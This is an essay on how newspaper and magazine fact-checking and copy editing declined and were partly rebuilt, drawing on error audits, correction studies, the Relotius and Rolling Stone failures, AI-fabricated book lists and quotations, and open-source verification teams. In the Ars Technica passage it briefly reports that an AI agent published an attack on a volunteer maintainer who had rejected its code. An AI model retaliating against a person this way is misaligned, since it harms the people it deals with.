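*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* is the most ambitious study of newspapers. In it, Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University compared the staff of national newspaper companies with the size of their papers. Across six dailies, average editorial content rose from 14.6 broadsheet pages in 1985 to 41 in 2006. The average company had 786 editorial employees in 1985 and 741 in 2004. Lewis and colleagues concluded that staffing had stayed roughly stable while the copy each journalist produced had tripled.

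The growth in pages is well documented, but the staffing figures are shaky. Each year's average covers only the companies that gave a breakdown that year, and it jumps from 427 in 1987 to 947 in 1990, then falls to 545 in 1991. National newsrooms surely did not double and halve in four years. If the comparison starts in 1995 instead of 1985, average staffing rises 39 percent by 2004 and editorial pages rise 48 percent, so copy per journalist hardly changes. Lewis and colleagues say that some of the later hiring reflects acquisitions and new websites. Their closer look at one company is more convincing. Between 1995 and 2004, the publisher of *The Sun* and the *News of the World* increased its editorial staff from 417 to 485, while *The Sun*'s editorial pages more than doubled. The evidence supports a large increase in workload, but the factor of three depends heavily on the choice of 1985.

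Nick Davies, the reporter who commissioned the research, used it to argue that journalists had a third of the time they once had. In *Arguing against Nick Davies*, Monck (2008) objected that counting employees leaves out freelancers, bought-in articles and agency copy, and that newspapers now printed fewer editions. He also asked why computers, databases, mobile phones and the internet should not have made journalists more productive.

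The Cardiff data support his point about agency copy. Lewis and colleagues analysed 2,207 domestic news stories that five newspapers published over two weeks in 2006, and found that 49 percent came wholly or mainly from news agencies or other media. Staff journalists did not write three times as much if agencies wrote half of it. But the newspapers still decided to print those stories, and relied on the agencies to have checked them. An industry correspondent at the Press Association, the main British agency, said he wrote about 10 stories a day, up from no more than three when he joined 25 years earlier, and usually spent no more than an hour on each.

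Monck considers the agencies among the most scrupulous news providers, and they may be, but newspapers can repeat their mistakes. In April 2006 the Press Association rewrote a parliamentary committee's press release about tax credits and reported a payment total for 2004–05 as the previous year's. The *Express* repeated the mistake the next day. Anyone who had compared the story with the press release could have found it.

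Magazine research editors report that better tools have made checking faster. In Columbia Journalism Review's *In the era of fake news, where have all the fact-checkers gone?* (2018), Cathy Garrard of *Redbook* and *Woman's Day* recalled checking three or four stories for an entire issue, and said she could now check two or three in a day. Robert Scheffler of *Esquire* said that if he still had seven checkers, they would have nothing to do. Falling staff numbers therefore somewhat overstate the loss of checking. But some of the time saved came from accepting weaker evidence. Another research editor in the article remembered having to phone Harvard to confirm that someone had graduated, whereas a checker would now accept the person's LinkedIn page. The tools also help most with facts that can be looked up, which were already the least likely to be wrong in Shapiro's study.

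The Cardiff team also looked for signs of checking in the stories themselves and found that 87 percent depended on one main source. Among those in newspapers, 19 percent thoroughly tested the source or put it in context with other information or views, 31 percent did so briefly and half did neither. Broadcasters did better, with thorough treatment in 42 percent of such stories. Only 112 newspaper articles depended on specific factual claims, and 12 percent of those corroborated the claims thoroughly.

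These results describe only the checking a reader could see, so a reporter who rang three people to confirm a press release and then printed it unchanged would count as having verified nothing. There is also no matching sample from the 1980s, so the analysis cannot show that checking declined. The evidence of decline comes from 42 journalists the team canvassed. Two thirds said checks on source material had decreased, and only one thought they had increased. Yet 34 of the 42 said journalists checked material from public relations firms always or more often than not. It is hard to tell how much of this checking was invisible to readers and how much did not happen.

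### The order in which checking weakened

Digiday's *‘I could hardly get up to go to the bathroom’* (2017) quotes an anonymous copy editor at *The New York Times* whose workload had risen after the newspaper reorganised its copy desk about six months earlier, but before it abolished the desk. Before the reorganisation, the editor might handle three stories in a night, with time to check facts and grammar. On a recent night there had been eight. "Now, we'll just give it a read, and off it goes," the editor said, and afterwards someone would notice a misspelled name or a wrong fact. This is one person's account, given during a labour dispute, and the night with eight stories may have been unusually bad.

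Together, the accounts suggest that checking weakens in five steps. The table separates what people in newsrooms described from what a reader has to infer.

| Step | What people described | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | Three or four days cut to one at *Canadian Business*; three stories a night becoming eight at the *Times* | How much came from rising output and how much from lost staff |
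| A narrower check | Names, dates and titles only, at *Canadian Business* and online at three of the 11 magazines | That more errors got through, which follows from Shapiro's figures |
| Triage by legal risk | At *Wired*, a review for accuracy, short of a fact-check, only for web stories that might bring a lawsuit; at *Mother Jones*, a more thorough check for such stories | That the neglected stories contained serious errors |
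| Authors check themselves | "Self-checked" arts stories at *Time*; three of the 11 magazines online | That authors found fewer errors than a checker would have |
| Correction after publication | Interns revising stories that were already live; readers reporting mistakes | That this caught less than a check beforehand |

Nobody has followed one desk through all five steps, so the order is also an inference. *Canadian Business* took the first two at once, when it doubled its schedule, and then partly reversed the second. *Time* let authors check their own work in the 1990s, well before most of the web practices in the table. At the magazines interviewed in 2016, several steps operated at once. An investigative feature got a full check, an urgent story got a quick look at its names and dates, and everything else depended on the writer. The five may be better understood as options an editor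 chooses among for each item. As output grows, more items get the options that take less work.

This also explains how a magazine could truthfully say that it still checked everything in print while the share of its output that was checked fell. It kept checking its print articles but published new material outside print without checking it. A company that adopts AI could end up in the same position if it carefully reviewed its important documents and sent out the rest unread.

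Another weakness of triage by legal risk is that it ranks stories by the danger to the publisher. An article that misstates the evidence on a diet may mislead many readers without giving anyone grounds to sue. Editors also disagreed about the legal risk of online errors. One told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin that these errors were less worrying because the magazine could take the story down, while another said the magazine was just as liable online as in print. They also disagreed about relying on corrections after publication. One editor said he could fix a mistake in five minutes, but another said that by then 50,000 people might know about it.

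### A weekly that used checkers to publish faster

*Us Weekly*, a celebrity magazine, responded to the same pressure by hiring checkers. Stephanie Fairyington, its former research chief, reports in her 2018 Columbia Journalism Review article that the website had two staff research editors, three freelance checkers and another for weekends, while the print edition had a separate team. Michael Steele, then the editor-in-chief, said that celebrity stories went stale in days, so the site had to publish quickly, and writers in a hurry made more mistakes. Writers and editors could start the next story sooner if someone else checked the last one.

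Steele's argument is about how to divide the work and does not depend on having plenty of time. At *Maclean's*, writers who had to check their own work had less time to write. The argument could also apply to a company where employees use AI to draft documents and would otherwise stop to check each one. But neither Steele nor Fairyington gives an error rate or a count of stories before and after, and both had reason to defend the system.

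Lori Segal, research director of *Allure* and *Teen Vogue*, used a quicker method. Her team, which included three research managers, covered print, video and other work, as well as websites that together published 55 to 70 posts a day. They checked the basics and anything legally sensitive, and deleted any fact they could not confirm. This saves time by publishing less, and it works only if the checker has the power to cut.

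American Media, the publisher of the *National Enquirer*, bought *Us Weekly* in April 2017 and laid off nearly 40 people, including Fairyington. It kept one research editor to check the whole website, which published about 60 posts a day. In an eight-hour day, he had eight minutes for each. Less than four months later the company let him go too, and it had not replaced him when Fairyington wrote her article the following February.

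## Accuracy audits and post-mortems: what the desks caught and missed

Nobody measured how many more errors reached readers of *Us Weekly* after its last website checker left. Counting published errors is hard because someone independent has to find them first. Since the 1930s, researchers have mostly found them by asking the people in the stories.

### Asking the people in the story

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed them to people mentioned in the stories, and asked what was wrong. Of the 591 stories he ended up with, 46 percent contained at least one error. Later researchers followed his method closely enough that their results form a rough series. Jonathan Stray reproduces the series in a blog post on measuring news accuracy, taking it from a 2005 paper by Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University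 of Oregon.

| Researcher | Year | Errors per story | Stories | Stories with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 0.77 | 591 | 46% |
| Brown | 1965 | 0.86 | 143 | 41% |
| Berry | 1967 | 1.52 | 270 | 54% |
| Blankenburg | 1968 | 1.17 | 332 | 60% |
| Marshall | 1974 | 1.12 | 267 | 52% |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 0.91 | 270 | 47% |
| Maier | 1999 | 1.13 | 286 | 55% |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 1.36 | 3,287 | 61% |

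The last figure is the highest, but the definition of an error changed between studies. In 1967 Fred Berry began to separate factual errors from subjective ones. Maier's 61 percent includes both kinds, and only 48 percent of his stories contained a factual error. Tillinghast estimated that in the five main studies up to the early 1980s, between half and two thirds of the errors that sources reported were matters of judgment, depending on how misquotations are classified. So some of the rise since 1936 may come from questionnaires that invited more kinds of complaint. The samples also differ, since Brown studied Oklahoma weeklies and Maier studied metropolitan dailies. I would not read a trend into the table, but every study found errors in at least two stories in five.

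People in the news may be poor judges of their own coverage. A politician may call a fair story distorted. Sources can also be too lenient, and William Blankenburg found that they were less critical of reporters they knew personally. When Tillinghast put sources' complaints to reporters, the reporters often insisted that the stories were accurate, and he concluded that much of what sources called error was a difference of opinion. In 2009, researchers in Ireland avoided relying on sources by checking 54 newspaper items themselves. They found at least one error in 29 of them, or 54 percent, which is close to the American figures, though the sample is very small.

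The errors were also mostly small. Maier's sources rated the factual ones 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The most common were misquotations, which appeared in 21 percent of stories, and inaccurate headlines, which appeared in 15 percent. Wrong names appeared in only 3 percent.

The headline errors reflect badly on the copy desk, because copy editors normally wrote the headlines. A copy editor with no stake in a story could still misunderstand it, as the one at *Newsweek* did with the carrots, and nobody independent read the headline afterwards except perhaps the slot. When sources explained why a story had gone wrong, they most often said that the reporter had not understood the subject. A copy editor who knew even less would have struggled to notice.

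Maier did his fieldwork in 2002 and 2003, according to Farhi's *Mistaken Nation* (*American Journalism Review*, 2012). Newspapers then employed about as many copy editors and layout editors as they ever had, so errors were common even with well-staffed desks. Farhi uses the study as evidence for an "Era of Error" driven by Twitter and smaller staffs, but the study's data predate both Twitter and the deepest cuts.

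An audit of this kind counts only the errors left after editing, not those the desk removed. Counts of removed errors are rare, but the head of the checking department at *Der Spiegel*, the German news weekly, told Digiday that a 2008 University of Hamburg paper had counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue. Many were presumably trivial. Even so, a desk can remove a thousand errors from an issue and still leave one in half the stories, so a high published error rate does not show that the desk was useless.

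### The Swiss comparison

Comparing countries with different editing systems might show what a desk contributes. For *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the American audit in 2008 on five regional dailies in each country. They mailed 1,000 stories per country and received 504 replies in Switzerland and 154 in Italy.

Swiss sources found factual errors in 60 percent of stories, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The Italian figure was 52 percent, but with a response rate of 15 percent the three researchers themselves treat it as exploratory. (The 61 percent in Maier's American series includes subjective errors, so it is the wrong number to set beside these.)

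One proposed explanation for the gap between Swiss and American error rates is editing. In Europe, reporters tended to review each other's work, while at least two full-time editors traditionally handled an American story before publication. If that accounted for the whole gap, the American system would have reduced the share of stories with factual errors by a fifth, from 60 percent to 48. But Swiss sources may have been stricter. They reported more errors and rated them as less serious, 2.5 against 2.8, which suggests they complained about things an American would have let pass. They also trusted their newspapers more. I doubt the comparison can establish more than a modest benefit from the desks.

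### How rarely newspapers corrected their errors

A news organisation that cuts checking before publication relies more on correction afterwards. Maier measured how often ten of the newspapers in his audit published corrections, counting only "hard" errors such as wrong names, figures and addresses. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) reports that he built a database of 1,220 stories in which sources had identified 2,615 factual errors, and found 23 corrections, equal to less than 2 percent of the stories. Slate reports that no paper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its own stories.

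Corrections failed at two stages. Most sources never told the newspaper about the error, and only 130 of the 1,220 (about 11 percent) said they had. In the *Let's Talk* issue of Nieman Reports, Maier (2009) explains that many thought the error too small to bother with, while others expected a correction to achieve nothing or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

Newspapers corrected four of the 130 stories about which a source complained, or 3 percent. They also corrected 19 of the other 1,090, or 1.7 percent, presumably because someone else noticed the errors. Complaining barely improved the odds of a correction. Some of the complaints may have been wrong, since Maier took the sources' word for the facts, but it is unlikely that 126 of the 130 were.

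Most American newspaper journalists told survey researchers that a correction "always" follows a detected error, but in 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman, Andy Alexander, discovered hundreds of unanswered correction requests, some from 2004. He wrote that reporters and editors could ignore them with little consequence, and that performance reviews did not usually mention them.

The same weakness would affect any organisation that releases AI output unread and relies on customers to report mistakes. Maier's sources were well placed to complain because they knew the events first-hand and could recognise an error immediately. Someone who receives an incorrect benefits decision or a plausible letter with a wrong figure often has no way to tell.

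### The missing before-and-after study

Since correction rates were so low, we can't infer much about how many errors a newspaper makes from the number of corrections it prints. *The New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. Jack Shafer, *Slate*'s press critic, attributed the rise to the paper soliciting complaints by email and through a toll-free number, and thought it a sign of rigour. National Public Radio's experience supports his view. After it adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years, and its journalists are very unlikely to have suddenly started making twenty times as many errors.

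This makes it hard to judge the best attempt at a before-and-after comparison. Justin Martin and Ralph Martins (2016) of Northwestern University in Qatar compared printed corrections at five newspapers in the year before and the year after each moved its copy editing out of the newsroom. According to the American Press Institute's summary, corrections fell at the Newport News *Daily Press*, rose at the Raleigh *News & Observer*, and stayed about the same at the *Hartford Courant*, the *Winston-Salem Journal* and the *Toronto Star*. Across all five, corrections of figures and arithmetic fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

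None of the newspapers seems to have changed its corrections policy during the move, which makes the correction counts easier to compare. But Martin and Martins studied newspapers that had moved copy editing elsewhere, usually to the parent company, not ones that had eliminated it. Their result is mildly reassuring about editing hubs, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody checks a story before publication. A newsroom with fewer editors may also have fewer people to handle complaints, so errors could rise while corrections stayed flat.

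The other evidence comes from ombudsmen, whom newspapers employ to look into complaints. In July 2009, under the headline "Fewer Copy Editors, More Errors", Alexander reported that the *Post* had gone from about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008. Two years earlier Manning Pynn, public editor of the *Orlando Sentinel*, had blamed a round of cuts there for an increase in published errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009) discusses both columns and accepts their conclusion, but gives no error rate for either newspaper. Both men heard from angry readers every day and had reason to notice a change, but complaints could also have increased because they had become easier to send.

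Maier wrote in 2009 that researchers had not yet assessed the toll of staff cuts on accuracy, and by 2012 he and Meyer had not repeated the audit. I know of no study that measures errors in the same way before and after a newspaper reduced or abolished its copy desk. The audits also covered print while a growing share of journalism appeared online, where editing was thinner. John Russial, also at Oregon, surveyed 155 American newspapers and found that only half always copy-edited stories they posted online, and a quarter of the larger papers never did.

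A newsroom could have produced the missing evidence with little work. Stray suggested taking a random sample of its stories and having someone who had not worked on them check each one. He calculated that a newsroom publishing 1,000 stories a month and checking two a day would know its monthly error rate to within about 10 percentage points, and its quarterly rate to within about 6. That would have been enough to detect a large rise in errors after a cut, though perhaps not a small one.

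### Whether readers notice editing

If readers noticed the difference editing makes, managers would have a commercial reason to keep their editors. Fred Vultee of Wayne State University, who had edited newspapers for 25 years, tested this with eight articles that news organisations had published without careful editing. He corrected their grammar, usage and style and made them clearer. He then asked 119 students each to rate four edited and four unedited articles on scales that ran up to 24, according to the American Press Institute.

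Edited stories scored higher on all four measures. Ratings rose from 10.2 to 12.8 for professionalism, from 12.4 to 14.5 for organisation, from 11.6 to 14.2 for writing, and from 7.5 to 8.8 for value, which covered whether a story was worth paying for. Value, the measure a publisher cares about most, rose least and stayed low. The Journalist's Resource reports that editing made effectively no difference to men's ratings of value, and that people who got most of their news from the internet valued the edited stories less than others did.

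A later experiment in *Here's What to Know About Clickbait* (Vultee, 2020) again found that editing influenced perceived quality or credibility more than headlines or stock pictures did. Other researchers have had mixed results. NewsLab describes two experiments with an article containing either no grammatical errors or ten. In one, 106 students rated the version with errors lower, but in the other, ratings from 166 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks showed no significant difference.

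All these experiments concern faults that a reader can see on the page. Vultee's students could recognise a clumsy sentence, but they could not tell whether a quotation was real. A publisher that cut its editors might therefore lose a little goodwill over grammar but, for years, lose none over invented facts. Vultee himself calls managers who move money from editing to reporting economically rational.

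### Der Spiegel and the limits of a large desk

Post-mortems show in more detail how desks fail, but not how often, because nobody commissions an inquiry into a story that a checker quietly fixed.

*Der Spiegel* had one of the largest checking departments in journalism, the Dokumentation, which examined every text in the magazine. In December 2018 the magazine revealed that Claas Relotius, a reporter who had won about 40 prizes and had written or contributed to some 60 of its articles, had invented people, scenes and documents. A commission of three people, two of them *Spiegel* journalists, published its findings the following May in Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). It found no sign that any colleague had known, and concluded that the checking department had missed errors that might have exposed him.

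Relotius sent the checkers after trivial points by saying he was unsure about them, and told them not to bother with others because he had got the information from the local police. When a detail contradicted the record or could not be found in it, he cited his own observation or files he claimed to have seen on the spot. He also blocked critical letters from readers and tried to stop the magazine from translating several articles into English. The translations would have let the people he wrote about read the articles.

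The question Charnley mailed out in 1936 would have exposed Relotius. In April 2017, a resident of Fergus Falls, the Minnesota town in one of his articles, tweeted at the magazine to ask why he had spent time there "if he was just going to write fiction", but nobody there noticed. That spring, a team from the magazine's television arm went to Iraq to film a boy from another article and found that he had a different name, was in a different prison, and was probably not the brother of the other boy in the story. Relotius talked them out of their doubts. They did not pursue it, partly because the Dokumentation had a strong reputation and they assumed it had already checked the article.

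Juan Moreno, a freelancer, finally exposed Relotius after editors paired them on a story about migrants and a border militia. In November 2018 Moreno noticed that *The New York Times* had identified the militia leader "Chris Jaeger" as Chris Maloof. He emailed his evidence to the checker responsible and asked him to keep it confidential. The checker replied the next day that he did only the normal verification of the text and otherwise had to believe the author.

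Moreno then went to the head of the department that published the story, who thought the accusation serious enough to warn the incoming editor-in-chief. They passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked him to respond, which gave him time to prepare more lies. Two weeks after the first call, the magazine ran a cover story on the climate. Relotius had written its opening, its ending and a middle passage, all set in Kiribati, a Pacific island nation he had never visited. On the same day, Moreno drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona at his own expense and showed a photograph of Relotius to another militiaman from the disputed story, who did not know him. Relotius confessed on December 13, after colleagues had opened his email account and found that he had doctored a message to prove his innocence.

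The first failure was a lack of access to independent evidence. The Dokumentation had archives, databases and many trained people, but its evidence for the scenes that made these articles famous was the author's word. The commission noted that someone could easily have contacted Maloof through Instagram or telephoned the photographer who took his picture. Rolzhausen made this kind of call for *The Atlantic*. In an English-language defence, quoted on the blog ayjay, *Der Spiegel* first said that it verified every fact, then explained that it relied on trust in the reporter for reporting from the scene. The blogger objected that the second statement contradicted the first.

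The editors above the checker were not independent either, because they admired Relotius. Ullrich Fichtner, the incoming editor-in-chief, wrote afterwards that an editor who receives such a text judges its drama and language and does not first ask whether it is true. That left a checker to ask, and he thought it was outside his job.

The magazine now requires reporters to document their research more fully, and a new ombuds office, which includes a checker and the head of the legal department, follows up tips. *The Relotius Scandal*, by Fehrle, the only outsider on the commission, argues that a repeat is "actually no longer possible" if people follow the rules. That seems too strong, since Relotius was willing to forge an email, though he would now have to forge far more of them.

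### Rolling Stone and a checker without a veto

In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. Her account was discredited within weeks. In April 2015, the magazine retracted the article and published a report it had requested from Columbia Journalism School, written by Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz.

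The article described three friends who met Jackie on the night of the alleged attack and discouraged her from reporting it. It quoted them under pseudonyms, but the writer, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had not spoken to them and got the quotations from Jackie. The friends later disputed the account and said they would have talked if asked. A call to any of them would probably have stopped the article.

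The checker caught the problem with one friend's quotation. She wrote on the draft that the magazine should attribute it to Jackie, and asked, "Any way we can confirm with him?" She raised it with the writer and the editor, who decided they were comfortable leaving the passage as it was. Readers never learned that nobody had contacted the friend. The head of the checking department told the investigators that editors senior to her had decided not to contact the friends.

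This desk was independent, and the checker could see from the notes what was missing, but the desk had no power to hold the story. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz considered whether money was to blame, because the magazine's editorial staff had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008, but concluded that a lack of resources did not cause the failure. *Rolling Stone* still paid professional checkers and gave them time, and one of them asked the right question.

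### Material that never reached a checker

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented books to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, and described each book's plot. A freelancer had produced the list with AI for King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, and admitted that he had not checked it. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the same supplement.

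The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. The paper had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring, and many readers connected the two events. But a larger desk would not have helped unless someone had sent it the supplement. Outside material went unchecked, although looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have been an easy, mechanical task. Newspapers had long trusted syndicators to do their own checking, as the British dailies trusted the Press Association.

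AI-generated material also got into newsrooms' own articles. In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library. An AI agent had published an attack on him after he rejected its code, and the article quoted his reaction in words he had never said. Ken Fisher, the site's editor-in-chief, told readers that an AI tool had generated the quotations, in violation of the site's rules. The reporter responsible said he had been ill and had used AI to pull quotations from Shambaugh's blog.

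The blog was public, so anyone at the site could have compared the quotations with it in a few minutes, but it seems that no independent reader did. Shambaugh spotted them himself. Like the sources in Maier's audit, he knew at once that the story was wrong, but he got a retraction within days, which most of them did not, probably because his blog had a large audience at the time.

A month later the European publisher Mediahuis suspended a senior journalist, a former head of its Irish newspapers, over invented quotations in his newsletter. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* had contacted people he quoted, and several said they had never made the statements. He admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them. A personal newsletter has no copy desk, so this was again an error in material that no desk checked. *NRC* found the invented quotations by the method Charnley used.

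### What more checkers would not have changed

Doubling the number of checkers at each organisation could have made the difference only at *Ars Technica*, and only if the extra reader's job had included comparing quotations with their source. *Der Spiegel* could have given two people the Relotius articles, and both would have verified the population of Fergus Falls and accepted his account of the conversations there. A second checker at *Rolling Stone* might have written the same query as the first. The extra checkers at the *Sun-Times* would not have seen the supplement either.

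More staff would help more with the ordinary errors in Maier's audit, such as wrong job titles, misspellings and careless headlines, because catching them depends on how long someone looks. But Maier cites research in which error rates fell markedly when reporters rechecked their work sentence by sentence and when someone held reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. Neither practice requires a larger desk, although both take time away from producing the next story.

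Reviewers of AI output could end up in either position. A reviewer who sees only the model's own description of its sources is like the checker who had to believe the author, and a reviewer with no authority to stop the output is like *Rolling Stone*'s checker. Hiring a second reviewer would not solve either problem.

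## How verification was rebuilt: restored copy desks and open-source teams

Some newsrooms reversed part of the decline. A few newspapers that had abolished their copy desks brought them back once the errors became embarrassing. Other newsrooms set up teams that use photographs, video and satellite images to establish where and when an event happened. Those teams avoid the weakness that Claas Relotius exploited at *Der Spiegel*, because they work from evidence that other people can examine. But they check far less material than a copy desk did. In 2026, two of the best-known teams lost staff or projects.

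### Copy desks that came back

In the mid-1990s a few regional American newspapers, including the *Wichita Eagle* in Kansas and the *Star Tribune* in Minneapolis, dropped their separate copy desks and moved copy editors into reporting teams or page production. John Russial, the Oregon professor who surveyed newspapers about online editing, criticised the experiment in an essay, "Goodbye Copy Desks, Hello Trouble". He wrote about it again in Poynter (2017) when *The New York Times* announced a plan to drop its own separate copy desk.

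The managers hoped that copy editors would learn a subject by sitting with the reporters who covered it, and that the two groups would quarrel less. They thought reporters could edit themselves better and perhaps write their own headlines. The change also saved money. Some managers dismissed the traditional desk as an archaic assembly line, and the *Times* described its own desk in almost the same way twenty years later.

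Staff did get along better, but too many mistakes reached print and the headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon began to rebuild their desks. Russial does not name those papers, so they may not include Wichita or Minneapolis, and he gives no count of errors before or after.

His explanation for the headlines is persuasive. On a traditional desk, a copy editor wrote the headline and the copy chief sent it back if it was weak, so criticism was part of every shift. He guesses that copy chiefs contributed to half the headlines in the *Times*. A copy editor who sits with reporters may have nobody nearby to criticize a weak headline.

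The other mistakes are harder to blame on the missing desk. Newspapers had recently switched to computer page layout, and copy editors did much of that work, which left them less time to read stories whichever team they belonged to. Russial had also opposed the experiment since the 1990s. His account is good evidence that managers regretted the change, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes came from losing an independent reader or from losing reading time.

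The papers could restore their copy desks partly because bad headlines are easy to see. Print advertising was also still fairly strong, so they could afford the posts. Few newspapers have had that money since. Russial warned the *Times* that "it's a lot easier to dismantle a copy desk than to rebuild one", and the style and standards desk the paper created two years later was a small fraction of the size of what it had closed.

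Cuts have continued elsewhere. According to *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026), the American newspaper chain Lee Enterprises laid off a small number of editorial staff, including copy editors, in August 2026. A company spokesperson said no reporters were affected.

### The flood of outside video

Editors set up the new teams because the public had begun sending them, and later posting online, pictures of events that no staff journalist had seen. On the day of the London bombings in July 2005, people sent the BBC more than 1,000 photographs and 20 videos within six hours, according to Richard Sambrook, who then ran its global news division. The BBC could not ignore this material, because some of it came from inside the Underground, where no news crew could go, but it had to check the material before broadcasting it because some might be hoaxes. That year it set up a small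 team, the user-generated content hub, to sort and check what arrived.

Storyful, an Irish company founded in 2010, offered a similar service to other newsrooms. Malachy Browne, who worked there in its early days, describes it in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. Its journalists monitored social media for news, and within months they were checking video from the uprisings in Libya, Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen and Syria. Later the company also managed rights for people who had filmed events and licensed the footage to news organisations, which paid for the footage and its verification together.

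Bellingcat came from outside journalism. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who had taught himself to identify weapons in videos of the Syrian war, launched the site in July 2014. That month a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, and Bellingcat's investigators used photographs and videos from social media to trace the launcher to a Russian military unit. They published their methods so that others could learn them.

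Browne joined *The New York Times* in 2016 and proposed a team of specialist reporters who would work with its video and graphics journalists, to combine Bellingcat's methods with the newspaper's larger reporting staff. After several early investigations, Dean Baquet, the executive editor, asked, "How do we scale this?" The unit began in 2017 and studied a few events a year in great depth. That year Baquet and Joseph Kahn abolished the paper's 109-person copy desk, which had read nearly everything the *Times* printed. The new unit had 17 staff by May 2022, according to *Detailed 'open source' news investigations are catching on* (2022), an Associated Press report published by The Independent. That year Kahn, who was about to succeed Baquet, called the unit one of the paper's most exciting areas of growth.

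The *Washington Post*'s team grew out of efforts that began in 2019 to verify potentially newsworthy video. In April 2022 the newspaper said it would add six people, doubling the team's size.

The BBC launched BBC Verify in May 2023 with about 60 journalists. Maher (2023), in *BBC unveils Verify team of 60 journalists*, reports that it brought together existing teams that already did open-source investigation, fact-checking and verification. Deborah Turness, then the chief executive of BBC News, said that the BBC did a lot of this work but "the audience doesn't actually know it because they don't see it". She hoped that people would trust the result if Verify let them watch the checking. The 2005 hub had the more basic job of deciding what the BBC could safely use. Since many of the 60 had been doing similar jobs, the launch probably added much less reviewing capacity than 60 new hires would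 have.

### Checking an air strike, step by step

Browne explained his method to the Reuters Institute using the example of a recent attack in Iran in which bombs hit a school. The first question was whether the attack had happened.

Open-source journalists usually begin by looking for the earliest copy of each video, using reverse image searches and the posting times on different accounts. A copy older than the supposed attack shows that someone put a new caption on old footage. The earliest copy may also lead to the person who filmed it, and the event can't have happened after that copy was posted. In the Iranian case, videos appeared on social media within about 30 minutes of each other.

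Next, a journalist works out where the camera was by matching fixed features, such as a road junction, a water tower or a line of roofs, to satellite images. Browne plots the videos and other evidence in Google Earth. The locations showed him that the attackers had struck both the school and an Iranian military facility beside it.

He then needed to know whether the two strikes belonged to the same attack. Posting times are only a rough guide, because one person may upload a video immediately and another may wait an hour, but shadows can help. Suppose a video shows a lamp post six metres high with a six-metre shadow on level ground. The tangent of the sun's elevation is the post's height divided by the shadow's length, so the sun must be 45 degrees above the horizon. On the March equinox at Tehran's latitude, about 35.7 degrees north, the sun reaches that height twice, roughly two hours before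 solar noon and two hours after. Shadows there point west of north in the morning and east of north in the afternoon, so the shadow's direction shows which of the two times is correct.

If the journalist misjudges the shadow's length by 10 percent, the estimated time shifts by about 20 minutes. That is precise enough to expose a video from the wrong part of the day, but not to show which of two explosions came first when people posted the videos half an hour apart. This is one reason to compare footage from several people. If two strangers filmed the same column of smoke from different streets, its shape and position should be consistent across both videos, and neither person could easily have faked the match.

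Browne concluded from the locations and timing that a single first wave of strikes had hit both the school and the military facility. He then compared the videos with satellite images and judged that the strikes were highly precise and probably used guided weapons. That pointed to a force already attacking military sites in the area. Browne thought the United States was most likely responsible, and the investigation produced questions for its government.

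As a last step, the journalists publish how they reached their findings. The *Times* explains much of this in the video or article itself, and sometimes adds a methods section or a social media thread. This persuades readers and can also prompt people who know more to come forward.

The early steps of an open-source investigation are stronger than the later ones. Anyone can open the same satellite image and confirm that the school stands next to a military facility, much as a magazine checker can confirm a date. Working out who dropped the bombs, and whether they meant to hit the school, takes inference and reporting. The magazine checkers Susan Shapiro studied rejected subjective points far more often than objective ones. Nobody has published a similar count for open-source teams, but their work probably gets harder in the same way.

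The method also improves on the check that Relotius defeated, which rested on his word alone. Browne could compare recordings from people who had no connection to the *Times*, and his readers can do the same. But the method requires that somebody filmed the event or a satellite passed over it. Most of what a newspaper prints, including nearly every private conversation, leaves no such record.

Browne's team has also used software to search for evidence. Early in the war in Gaza, Israel told civilians to flee to areas in the south it had designated as safe, and the team wanted to know whether Israel was dropping its largest bombs there. Those bombs leave distinctive craters in sandy ground, so the team used an AI model to mark possible craters in satellite images taken before and after the bombing. A reporter then checked the results one by one, since the model could, for example, mark a water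 tower that looks like a crater from above or a crater from an earlier conflict.

This is a promising way to divide the work, because the model can scan an area too large for a reporter and the reporter can reject its false alarms. But the reporter saw only what the model had marked, so any crater the model missed would stay out of the count unless someone also searched a sample of the unmarked ground by hand. This mattered little to the investigation, since even a low count established that the bombs had fallen in the safe areas. It would matter much more to a company using AI to estimate how much fraud its records contain.

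### Why editors paid for it

An open-source team is easier for an executive to justify than a copy desk because it publishes work under its own name, while a copy editor's best work is catching errors before readers see them. The *Times* unit's "Day of Rage", a 40-minute reconstruction of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, had nearly 7.3 million views on YouTube by May 2022. The *Post*'s reconstruction of George Floyd's last moments had almost 6.5 million, and its study of the deaths at a Travis Scott concert in Houston had more than 2 million. "Day of Rage" and a *Post* video on the clearing of protesters from Lafayette Square in Washington both won duPont-Columbia awards for broadcast and digital journalism.

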